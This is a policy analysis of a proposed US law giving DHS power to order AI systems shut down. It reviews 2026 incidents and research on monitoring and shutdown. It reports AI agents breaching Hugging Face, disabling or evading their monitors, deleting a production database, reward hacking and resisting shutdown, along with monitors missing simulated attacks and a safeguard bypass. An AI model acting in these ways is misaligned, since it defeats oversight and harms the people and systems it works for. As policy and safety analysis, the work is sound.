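A system's goals are also hard to establish. OpenAI could not explain the October cases, and METR's account of the July agents' motives differs from OpenAI's first account. A company with 15 days to file a report will often not know what its system was trying to do. Whether the system switched off a monitor without permission would be a simpler test, because a company can usually check that in its logs.

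The bill probably covers two incidents that OpenAI did not rank among its most severe, but probably does not cover the one OpenAI called unprecedented.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that only publishes weights would probably not be a covered entity, however much the model cost to train. It does not operate the model for anyone, and a download is not much like a "programmatic interface" or a "hosted service", which let people use a model running on someone else's computers. A free download also brings in no direct revenue.

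A developer that publishes a model's weights and also sells hosted access could qualify because of the hosted version. Another company that downloaded the model and charged customers to use it could also qualify, but only if it earned $500 million that way. If twenty companies each earned $100 million from hosting the same model, the bill would cover none of them. It also would not cover someone who runs the model privately.

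This gap may grow. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to those of its own agents. DHS could narrow the gap by rule, because the factors it must consider include how a developer makes its weights available. But the bill does not indicate whether that factor is a reason to include these developers or to leave them out. If they were included, it would also be unclear what a developer could do about copies on other people's machines.

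### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The claim by Rep. Ted Lieu's office that the bill also deals with the Anthropic case is, if anything, weaker than its claim about the breach. In the Anthropic case, the government was worried about misuse. Nobody had died, Anthropic knew of no damage, and the models had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor.

It is hard to see how DHS could have used this bill to issue an emergency order on 12 June. The only remaining ground is loss of control, which could apply if a model that someone has talked past its safeguards counts as pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. But that reading would make every successful bypass a loss of control, including the trivial ones that users share online. The people who found the bypass in Fable 5 were also Amazon researchers looking for weaknesses, which sounds like red-teaming.

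The part of the bill that does fit would require covered companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or DHS had identified as posing a risk of a covered incident or of a violation of law or the terms of service. This provision is aimed at misuse and applies even if no incident has happened. But it only requires companies to have the ability to suspend, which Anthropic already had.

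### Too narrow and too broad

Critics of the testing exclusion are right that the bill would probably not cover the event that made it urgent. DHS could solve part of this problem through rulemaking, by changing the definition of "covered entity" to clearly include unreleased models. But it could not change the exclusion, because that is in the definitions of "covered incident" and "loss of control".

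The sponsors' announcement presents the OpenAI breach as a problem that the bill addresses, but it also refers to future incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue. A defender of the bill could say that it is about AI systems in use, and that tests need better containment instead. Fox News made roughly this point when it wrote that a kill switch cannot replace secure testing infrastructure. That distinction would be reasonable if the sponsors had not used the OpenAI breach as an example.

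The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" may also be too broad, since it could describe many ordinary failures. It does not cover a chatbot that gets a date wrong, because the chatbot has made a mistake and is not pursuing anything. But a coding agent that is supposed to fix a program, and instead finds a way to make the program's tests pass, arguably has a goal its developer did not intend. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it is common. OpenAI noted that most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. When a customer's agent does this at work, the exclusion for testing does not apply, and the incident can count however little harm it causes.

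It is hard to know how many reports this would produce. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies even before it investigated the July breach, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but any that happened in tests would not count. A court would probably read the general phrase in light of the examples that follow it, which are all more serious than a coding shortcut. DHS would also have to keep any order proportionate to the incident, so it would be unlikely to shut down a model because an agent cheated on a coding job. The greater risk is that companies facing a daily fine for failing to report would tend to report everything, and CISA would have to pick out the important cases.

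The bill excuses "de minimis" violations that a company corrects within 30 days. This would help a company that filed a report slightly late, but it would not change whether the event counts as an incident.

Lieu may want a fairly broad definition of loss of control. In August he cited an April case in which an agent deleted a company's production database. Unless the damage reached $100 million, the bill would cover that case only if it counted as loss of control. The agent was more or less pursuing the goal it had been given, so the case would qualify only on a generous reading of the definition.

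Neither sponsor seems to have answered either complaint directly. Lieu came closest on 1 December, while discussing federal AI rules in general. Saxena reported that he argued Congress should set broad standards and let agencies carry them out, because specific requirements written into law might need revisiting as the technology changes. His bill takes that approach to the thresholds, which DHS would have to revisit every year, but it fixes the definitions of incidents in statute, so only Congress could amend them. A committee could address the worst of the problem with one sentence during markup, for example by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

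## What the government could order and how a company could contest it

The bill would create a standing duty for companies and a power for DHS to issue emergency orders. The duty would not take effect until DHS issued its rules, due 90 days after enactment. The emergency power does not depend on those rules and would apparently take effect the day the president signed the bill. In the first months, DHS could therefore order a company to do something that no rule yet required it to be able to do.

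### From a standing duty to an emergency order

The rules would require a covered company to have the off switches already described, from suspending a single account to shutting the whole system down. The House text also requires DHS to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", meaning measures that range from slowing a system to switching it off, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. DHS would have to consider these things but not adopt them, so it could issue rules that require only the basic off switch. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies could spend three months under binding rules before they saw the government's advice on how to comply.

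The bill does not list what a company's 15-day incident report must contain. DHS could act without waiting for the report, based on a victim's complaint or its own intelligence. It could subpoena documents and testimony, and investigate abroad where other laws allow. Nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from public-records laws, which might make companies more candid but would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

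DHS could issue an order once its Secretary, acting through CISA's director, determined that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block the finding. The bill sets no standard of proof for the finding and doesn't require DHS to hear from the company beforehand or give it reasons.

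Under the bill's text, DHS could use this power only against a model that had already done something that counted as a covered incident. If CISA became convinced that a model was about to bring down a power grid, but the model had not yet caused a covered incident, DHS could not use the power against it. The words "credible risk" appear in the bill only among the things DHS must consider when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. The sponsors and Politico have described the power more broadly. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu referred to slowing or shutting down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", Lieu wrote in August of a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", and Politico wrote of models that the government "deems too dangerous".

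In another way, the power is broader than the sponsors describe. A system that hides an action from its monitor meets the definition of an incident, even if no catastrophe follows. DHS could also, in principle, issue an order over an incident that happened a year earlier and that the company had since fixed, though it would struggle to justify a drastic order.

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which is the main limit on what DHS could demand. Lieu's article promised a stricter rule, "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do," but the bill would not require DHS to try a milder measure first or show that one would fail. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, read the bill much as Lieu does, as a graduated response that might slow a system in one case and stop it in another.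 A careful official would probably use it that way. But the list of actions that the order provision refers to does not include slowing a system down, so DHS would have to rely on the words "may include" to order it.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper by Georgetown University researchers, recommends that anyone issuing a shutdown order ask a stricter question, namely which measure or combination of measures would halt the incident with the least disruption. The drafters did not make this a legal test, but a committee still could.

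After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the technical records of what the system did. As far as practicable, it would have to tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them. It would also have to confirm to DHS that it had complied, which DHS would have to verify through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. DHS would then have to report to Congress on the incident, the finding behind the order and each action it had ordered. The report would have no deadline, and DHS would not have to publish it.

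Preserving the weights makes it possible to restart a system, but the bill has no procedure for lifting an order. An order has no end date, and DHS would not have to renew or review it. DHS could presumably withdraw an order at any time, but a company that repaired its model in the fourth month would have no right under the bill to a decision on whether it could restart the model.

### An appeal, day by day

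Suppose the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026 and DHS writes its rules on time, by 31 March. On Tuesday 1 June 2027 a company discovers that its model has been disabling its own monitoring while working for customers. The company's report is due on Wednesday 16 June, but a customer tells DHS about the problem first. At noon on Monday 7 June, DHS orders the company to stop inference.

The company has until noon on Wednesday 9 June to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The model stays off in the meantime, because a petition does not pause the order. If the company files right at the deadline, DHS has until Monday 14 June to decide, and the petition is automatically refused if DHS does nothing by then. The company could therefore lose its petition two days before its report on the incident is due.

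The petition goes back to the Secretary, again acting through CISA's director. This is normal for a request to reconsider, but nobody independent reviews the case in the first week unless the company goes to court. Two days is also very little time to work out what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI needed ten days just to find and stop every version of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, and its first explanation of why the models acted as they did turned out to be incomplete.

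The company can also challenge the order in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. It has 60 days to file, until Friday 6 August, but the court has no deadline for ruling. The bill doesn't require the company to ask for reconsideration first, so it could probably file on 7 June, the day of the order. It could also ask the court to suspend the order during the case, which appeals courts can ordinarily do and the bill doesn't forbid. The judges might be reluctant, though, to overrule DHS about an emergency on a few days' evidence.

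The export controls in the Anthropic dispute lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June 2026. Under the bill's deadlines, Anthropic would have had an answer to a petition by 19 June at the latest and until 11 August to go to court, but it had settled with the government long before August. Many disputes under the bill would probably also end in a settlement, because a company that is losing money every day has more to gain from a deal with DHS than from winning a case months later.

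### Fines of up to $20 million a day

A company that failed to maintain an off switch or report an incident could be fined up to $2 million a day. The limit is $20 million for violating the emergency provisions. The higher limit covers everything a company must do after an order, so it could also apply to a company that stopped its model but did not preserve the telemetry.

DHS could impose either fine only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill guarantees no other hearing, and the order itself takes effect without one. In setting the amount of a fine, DHS would have to consider, among other things, how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and whether the company had acted in good faith or disclosed the violation itself.

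These fines would burden some companies far more than others. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order would take roughly 15% of it. Sixty days of defiance would cost at most $1.2 billion, while the company took in about $8.2 billion. If the model covered by the order earned most of that money, OpenAI could afford to defy the order for a while. A company that barely met the bill's $500 million threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its covered technology. The maximum fine would be more than fourteen times that, and even the lower fine would exceed it.

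For a company as large as OpenAI, a court order would probably matter more than the fines. DHS could refer an actual or imminent violation to the Attorney General, who could sue. A judge could then order the company to comply, and it would be in contempt of court if it defied the order.

The company would carry out the government's order, and the government could not operate the switch itself. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* called the bill's shutdown capability a backdoor and compared it to a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access. The bill does not give the government that kind of access, though an off switch may still create security risks.

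The 30-day grace period for trivial violations also covers "a technical defect that results in a violation", and the text does not require the defect to be trivial. If DHS ordered a shutdown and the off switch failed because of a software fault, a literal reading of the bill would treat the company as never having violated it if the company fixed the fault within 30 days. That would be strange for a bill about working off switches, and the drafters presumably had small bugs in mind. A court might well read the exception that way.

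### The powers the government already has

The government got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline with a letter. Three days later, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explained the probable mechanism. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under another rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

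Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal basis was plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely was an export. The House had seen a gap in the law and passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which came after Bloomberg had published the letter, was more skeptical. Commerce had relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, but had restricted access for foreign nationals everywhere. A foreigner who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce had also decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as releasing it.

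Commerce's likely reply was that access can leak the technology anyway, through distillation, in which somebody sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of foreign laboratories doing this. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. *Harvard Law Review* saw little reason to treat distillation differently.

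Other laws fit no better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many US sanctions, lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners, and the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Another emergency order on communications technology targets foreign products entering the country. Harvard Law Review concluded that no single set of powers squarely supported what Commerce had done.

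These powers also depend on some foreign connection. The June letter affected Anthropic's American customers only because the company could not reliably tell who was foreign. If an AI agent running in Virginia attacked a company in New York, an export control would be poorly suited to stopping it. The bill would let the government stop a system for everyone, including Americans, under a law written for that purpose.

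The bill would also give the company more protection than it had in June. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, noted that the directive came with no warning or transition period. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. An order under the bill could arrive just as suddenly, but the company would have to tell its users, DHS would have to tell Congress, and the company could contest the order in a court the bill names.

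However, the bill would leave the older powers in place. Commerce could send the same letter again, and might have to, because Anthropic's models had probably not caused the kind of incident the bill covers. Lieu was right to argue in August that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", but the procedure in his bill is for a different kind of emergency. A future administration that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could try an export control instead.

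Lieu has also compared the bill to product recalls. He wrote that the Food and Drug Administration orders contaminated food off the shelves, and that other agencies act against hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison is partly fair, but these agencies usually have to do more before they can give an order. The Food and Drug Administration must first give a food company the chance to recall the product itself. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to offer a hearing before it orders a recall, and goes to a judge if the hazard is too urgent to wait. Lieu's bill would let the government issue an order before the company can contest it. That is easier to defend while a system is attacking someone than weeks after an incident has ended.

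### The risk of political use

DHS would need a covered incident before issuing an order, would have to keep the order proportionate, and might have to defend it in court. The conservative site Townhall therefore overstated the government's power in a headline the day after Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, which warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim" (Charles, 2026, *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*). Still, DHS itself would decide whether an incident had happened, what response was proportionate and whether to reconsider. The definition of loss of control is also loose enough that a determined official could probably find an incident at most large AI companies.

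More sober critics have raised similar concerns. The summary of *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), which discusses kill switch proposals generally, calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what and when. The bill specifies who, but only partly specifies on what and when. According to the CyberScoop article, CISA would have far too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk. That is true of which companies and systems the bill covers, but not of which incidents it covers.

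Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes these worries easier to take seriously. The Department of Defense declared the company a supply chain risk, a move Rozenshtein called legally dubious. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in that dispute, according to Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. When the export controls followed in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated them, writing that they vindicated the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

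This doesn't prove that the controls were a punishment. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was, and outsiders had little evidence to judge by. R Street, a free-market think tank, asked in *The Fable Fiasco* whether the government now had a kill switch "every time a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim".

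The bill would have made a purely political order harder to issue. DHS would have needed to find a covered incident at Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit could eventually have overturned a finding that had no evidence behind it. That process is better than what Rozenshtein called a "standardless export letter". But all three officials involved in the finding serve the president, so consultation among them adds more expertise than independence. A company that wins in court can also still lose most of what it was fighting for if its customers move to a rival while its best model is offline.

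Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a different safeguard a few days before the letter arrived. In an essay that Rozenshtein quoted, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favoritism. The bill doesn't require an assessment by anyone outside the government. A proposal from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, comes closer to what Amodei wanted. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explained that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a private verifier found too dangerous to release. The government would have to persuade a judge before the model went offline. That protects companies better, but it is better suited to deciding whether a model can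 be released than to responding to an attack already under way.

Supporters of Lieu's bill have spent more time on the objection that it would slow the industry down than on the objection that the government could abuse it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster". Their best answer on abuse is Lieu's point about procedure, that a government with no proper power in an emergency will probably use an improper one, as it arguably did in June. This argument would be stronger if the bill limited the use of export controls against AI models. Some supporters want more than the bill provides. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, said the government must be able to shut systems down "when they threaten national security". The bill has no such trigger,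 and a power that broad is close to what its critics fear.

DHS might also get what it wanted without issuing an order. A company that would otherwise resist an informal request, as Anthropic did in June, might agree if it knew DHS could follow up with a shutdown order and a $20 million daily fine. There would then be no order to report to Congress or challenge in court.

An order to stop inference would also cut off foreign customers. The CyberScoop article argued that the bill would reinforce European fears that Washington could turn off American technology at will. That is plausible, although Europeans had already seen from the June letter that this could happen without the bill.

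### Users and free speech

An order could affect millions of people who had nothing to do with the incident. They would get a notice, but the bill gives only the company a right to petition DHS or go to the D.C. Circuit.

This matters most when an order targets particular people. After a covered incident, DHS could order a company to suspend individual users, an ability the bill would require the company to have. Those users could include anyone the Secretary had identified as likely to break the product's terms of service. Terms of service forbid many legal activities, so DHS could in theory use a company's rules against someone it disliked. The requirement that orders be proportionate should prevent this if the user had no connection to the incident, but the user would have to rely on the company to make that argument.

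An order may also raise a First Amendment problem. Legion Legaltech sued over the export controls on 23 June, arguing that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials. Harvard Law Review linked the legal exception for such materials to the constitutional value of free access to information. The bill contains no similar exception, but a company ordered to take a widely used model offline could argue that the order unconstitutionally restricts access to information.

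DHS could fairly easily defend an order that stopped a system for disabling its monitor, since the order would have nothing to do with what anyone had said. It would have a harder time defending an order that suspended users for their questions or stopped a model from discussing a subject.

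## Whether a shutdown order could be carried out

Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If a company ordered to stop a hosted model controls every machine involved, the shutdown is mostly a matter of engineering and preparation. Stopping the model is much harder if someone else has a copy, or if hospitals and banks depend on the service.

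### Stopping a hosted model

A popular hosted model runs as many identical copies, often spread across several data centers, some of which the developer rents. Software distributes users' requests among the copies, and the quickest step in a shutdown is to make that software refuse new requests. This may not stop work already under way, such as an agent halfway through a long job, so the company also has to end the sessions in progress and then stop the copies. Hosting systems often restart a copy that fails, so engineers have to turn off automatic restarts too, or the model may come back.

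The company's own staff may also be running the model for research or testing, perhaps through a separate system. They may be running several versions, as OpenAI's staff were in July. To obey an order quickly, a company would need an up-to-date list of every version and everywhere it runs, which the bill does not explicitly require.

Passwords and other credentials that an AI agent has obtained can still work after the model stops. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that deals with this problem. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company account in an emergency, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

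Some customers get a model through a cloud company instead of directly from its developer. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Anthropic's models. If the cloud company runs the model on its own machines, closing the developer's own service would not stop it. The developer would need the cloud company's cooperation or a technical way to disable the model there. The bill would let DHS give orders only to a covered entity, so unless the cloud company qualified as one, DHS would have to rely on whatever the developer's contract allowed.

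In *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advised developers to settle such matters in advance by keeping control over access to their models, taking care when partners hold the weights, and writing contracts that let them restrict a model customers are already using.

### Throttling, suspension and earlier versions

The bill apparently takes the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework" from the same paper. O'Brien and his coauthors wanted developers to prepare for dangers that testing before release had missed, or that appeared later as people found ways to make a released model more capable. They proposed five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They borrowed the procedure from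 cybersecurity, where teams prepare and monitor for incidents, respond to them, and then repair the system and learn from the incident. A 2024 follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, added that the corrections depend on continuous monitoring and on thresholds for deciding when to use them.

Under the bill, DHS would consider a similar range of measures. If a coding agent started switching off its monitors while working for customers, the company could throttle it by slowing its output, limiting access or giving it less computing power. That would give staff more time to investigate, but the agent could still switch off monitors. Disabling a capability would probably work better, because the company could stop the model from running programs and still let it answer questions. If that was not enough, the company could suspend the model or shut it down. The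 bill does not explain the difference, although "suspend" suggests the company expects to bring the model back.

The bill also lists moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This would help customers, but an earlier version may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a company might have to withdraw previous versions too if it could not tell whether reverting to them would solve the problem.

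Their paper lists four forms of shutdown, which help show how much the bill leaves open. A company could take the model off the market, cut power to the part of the data center that runs it, destroy the model, or keep it offline until an independent review approved its return. The bill rules out destroying the model after an emergency order by requiring the company to preserve the weights. It includes nothing like the independent review, which would give companies a way to bring a repaired model back online.

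The paper also suggested cutting off everyone except an approved list of users. The government did something similar in June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed restricted, as Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. The bill does not list this option, but DHS could probably get the same result by ordering a company to suspend all other users.

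All these measures depend on somebody noticing the problem. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has had an AI monitor read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Axios reported that the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own assessment, and the company made it after learning what to look for.

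Anthropic has published less encouraging results for the monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. It tested the monitor on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitor missed half of them every time and reliably caught only eight. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Gaps in monitoring could leave a company unaware that it needs to shut a model down, even if it is able to do so.

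### Copies the developer does not control

O'Brien and his coauthors limited their proposal to models that a developer or its partners host. For models whose weights anyone can download, they called the restrictions "largely unenforceable". A developer can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but an order to the developer would not bind people who already have the files, including anyone who stole them.

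This independence can help defenders, as it did when Hugging Face used a downloaded model to analyze the July attack, but it would also protect an attacker.

A leaked model could also be used to attack a hosted one. In a hypothetical case from the 2023 paper, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past another company's safeguards, faster than that company can fix them. The company withdraws its own model completely, deciding against keeping it open to trusted customers because attackers could break into their accounts. A DHS order in a case like this could shut down the hosted model but not the leaked one the attackers were using.

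A US developer can turn off its own servers in Ireland much as it would in Virginia, but if a foreign company or government has the weights, the US government needs help from abroad to shut the model down. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that Chinese authorities recognized that AI incidents could cause a catastrophe, but that their emergency preparedness mechanisms were still underdeveloped.

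One way around the problem would be to control the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid license, so that withdrawing the license would stop any model running on them. Axios reported that versions of the technology exist but need to be made harder to bypass. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the technology into all of those chips. The bill includes no such controls.

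### If a system tries to stay on

Researchers have found that some AI models resist shutdown in tests. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Wichita State University researcher Gruetzemacher notes this finding and argues that governments need to respond differently to accidents than to systems that deliberately work against human control.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. These are automatic measures prepared in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too far. If an AI system resists being shut down, people would need to escalate, from isolating it to cutting off networks and computing power. In the worst cases, the government might have to shut down power supplies and accept catastrophic damage.

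The bill fits best in Gruetzemacher's category of circuit breakers, which includes "regulatory emergency shutdowns" for incidents in the middle of three severity classes. But officials would first have to find that an incident had occurred, so an order under the bill would not be automatic.

Stopping a hostile system may not be enough either, because it could have left dormant copies on other machines. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to eliminate the threat before they lift any restrictions. The bill does not require anyone to look for other copies or confirm that the system is safe to restart.

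Gruetzemacher uses "loss of control" much more narrowly than the bill does. The definition, taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, covers only systems that operate outside anyone's control and for which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A model that its developer can easily turn off would not qualify, so the incidents that a shutdown order could handle best would probably not count as loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense.

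The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a scale on which level 2 can mean isolated incidents in products in use, and level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Most of the bill's definitions do not require harm, so DHS could order a shutdown at around level 2, when the off switch probably still works. The bill's broad definition of loss of control is legally worrying, but it could make an order more useful in practice.

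Two RAND studies from 2025 also support acting early. One of them, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the danger.

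The other study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), used four two-hour exercises to explore how officials would respond. The exercises had 50 participants in total, including 17 current or former US government officials. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council in a scenario where a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

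In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down the affected systems but doubted that the government currently had the ability to do it on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Some suggested that machines would need physical switches, in case an attacker had taken over their software.

The exercises measured participants' opinions and did not test any real shutdown system, and the scenario was extreme. But Smith and colleagues had recruited seven current or former top government officials, and if such officials did not know how a shutdown would work, the government probably had no widely known plan for one. The bill would have helped little in the scenario because the agents were already on machines that no AI developer controlled.

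In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do by itself at that point. One option was to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimated that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The detonations could wreck the power grid, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Ordinary buildings might still protect much of the equipment from the pulses.

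Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet, which has too many alternative routes to stop easily, and releasing specialized AI to hunt the rogue system, though that AI might also get out of control. None of these options was likely to be reliable. Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, so the paper doesn't show that every response would fail. But it does give a good reason to stop a dangerous system while the system still runs only on its developer's machines.

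### Hospitals, banks and utilities

Businesses worry that a service they depend on could suddenly disappear. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a government-ordered shutdown could interrupt a company's operations unless it had another model ready to take over immediately.

The 2023 paper raised the same concern and warned that a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries. It also said that a model becomes harder to withdraw as more people rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it.

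Fable 5 was also only three days old when Anthropic disabled it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models were not affected, so customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. Losing Fable 5 for 19 days was an inconvenience for most of them, but losing a model could cause much more trouble for a hospital that had used it every day for a year.

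The bill addresses this risk only by directing DHS to consider backup systems and the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. The provision on emergency orders contains neither safeguard. It ties an order to the seriousness of the incident and does not mention harm from the shutdown itself. Any sensible Secretary would consider that harm, and a court might treat it as part of proportionality, but a committee could remove the doubt by requiring DHS to consider critical infrastructure before issuing an order.

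The AI company would have to notify users "as soon as practicable" after receiving an order, so a hospital might hear about the shutdown only after losing the service. The bill doesn't require the hospital to have a backup or the company to provide one.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested letting critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, keep access while other users lost it. That could work if criminals were misusing a model that otherwise behaved normally. But if the model itself was disabling monitors, a hospital's agents would be as suspect as everyone else's. The hospital would have to fall back on a simpler system or on people who still knew how to do the work.

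The obvious replacement would be a model from another developer, but that developer might not have enough computing power if many customers tried to switch at once. A bank may also need to retest an agent built around one model before trusting it to run on another. Larger companies can prepare for this, but a small clinic probably can't afford two AI systems in case the government turns one off.

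### CISA's staff and expertise

CISA would have to write the rules, judge incidents and check that companies had obeyed. Nearly 1,000 of its employees, almost a third of the workforce, have quit or lost their jobs since President Trump took office in January 2025, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). That suggests roughly 2,000 remained before the agency started to rebuild. In August, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, and several colleagues asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to examine the effects of the staff losses.

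CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has acknowledged the gaps and announced plans to hire 300 people. By 9 September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Andersen was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. Geller (2026) was more optimistic in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. But even if all 300 start work, they will replace fewer than a third of the people who left.

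Geller reported that CISA was also still completing a rule on reporting cyber incidents, which Congress ordered in a 2022 law. In October, the agency set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Lieu's bill would give CISA 90 days to write rules for AI companies, so if the bill passed in December, the agency would have to write them during that review.

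More staff would not necessarily give CISA the right expertise. Its knowledge of cyberattacks would help with an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but the agency might also have to judge what an AI system was trying to do. METR's investigators needed six days at OpenAI to study the July agents' motives. The RAND participants wanted the government to be able to analyze AI models quickly, but many pointed out that most people who could do this worked for private companies.

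CISA could get some help from the Commerce Department's AI testing center, but the government would still depend heavily on the AI company's own records, at least at first.

Some incidents would be easier to judge. If a company's logs showed that an agent had removed its monitor, CISA could confirm the removal without knowing why the agent did it. But a decision involving three senior officials would probably take longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its own staff. The July agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. A company that recognized such an attack and wanted to stop it would probably do so before DHS could issue an order.

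An order would be more useful if the company refused to act, or if it wrongly believed it had already shut everything down. In the second case, the government would have to check the company's servers, including those in rented data centers. The bill requires DHS to verify compliance but provides no money for inspectors.

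## July to October 2026: endorsements, criticism and no committee vote

The groups that endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act when it came out all campaign for AI safety rules. None of them develops AI or represents the hospitals, banks and other businesses that would lose a service if the government shut a model down.

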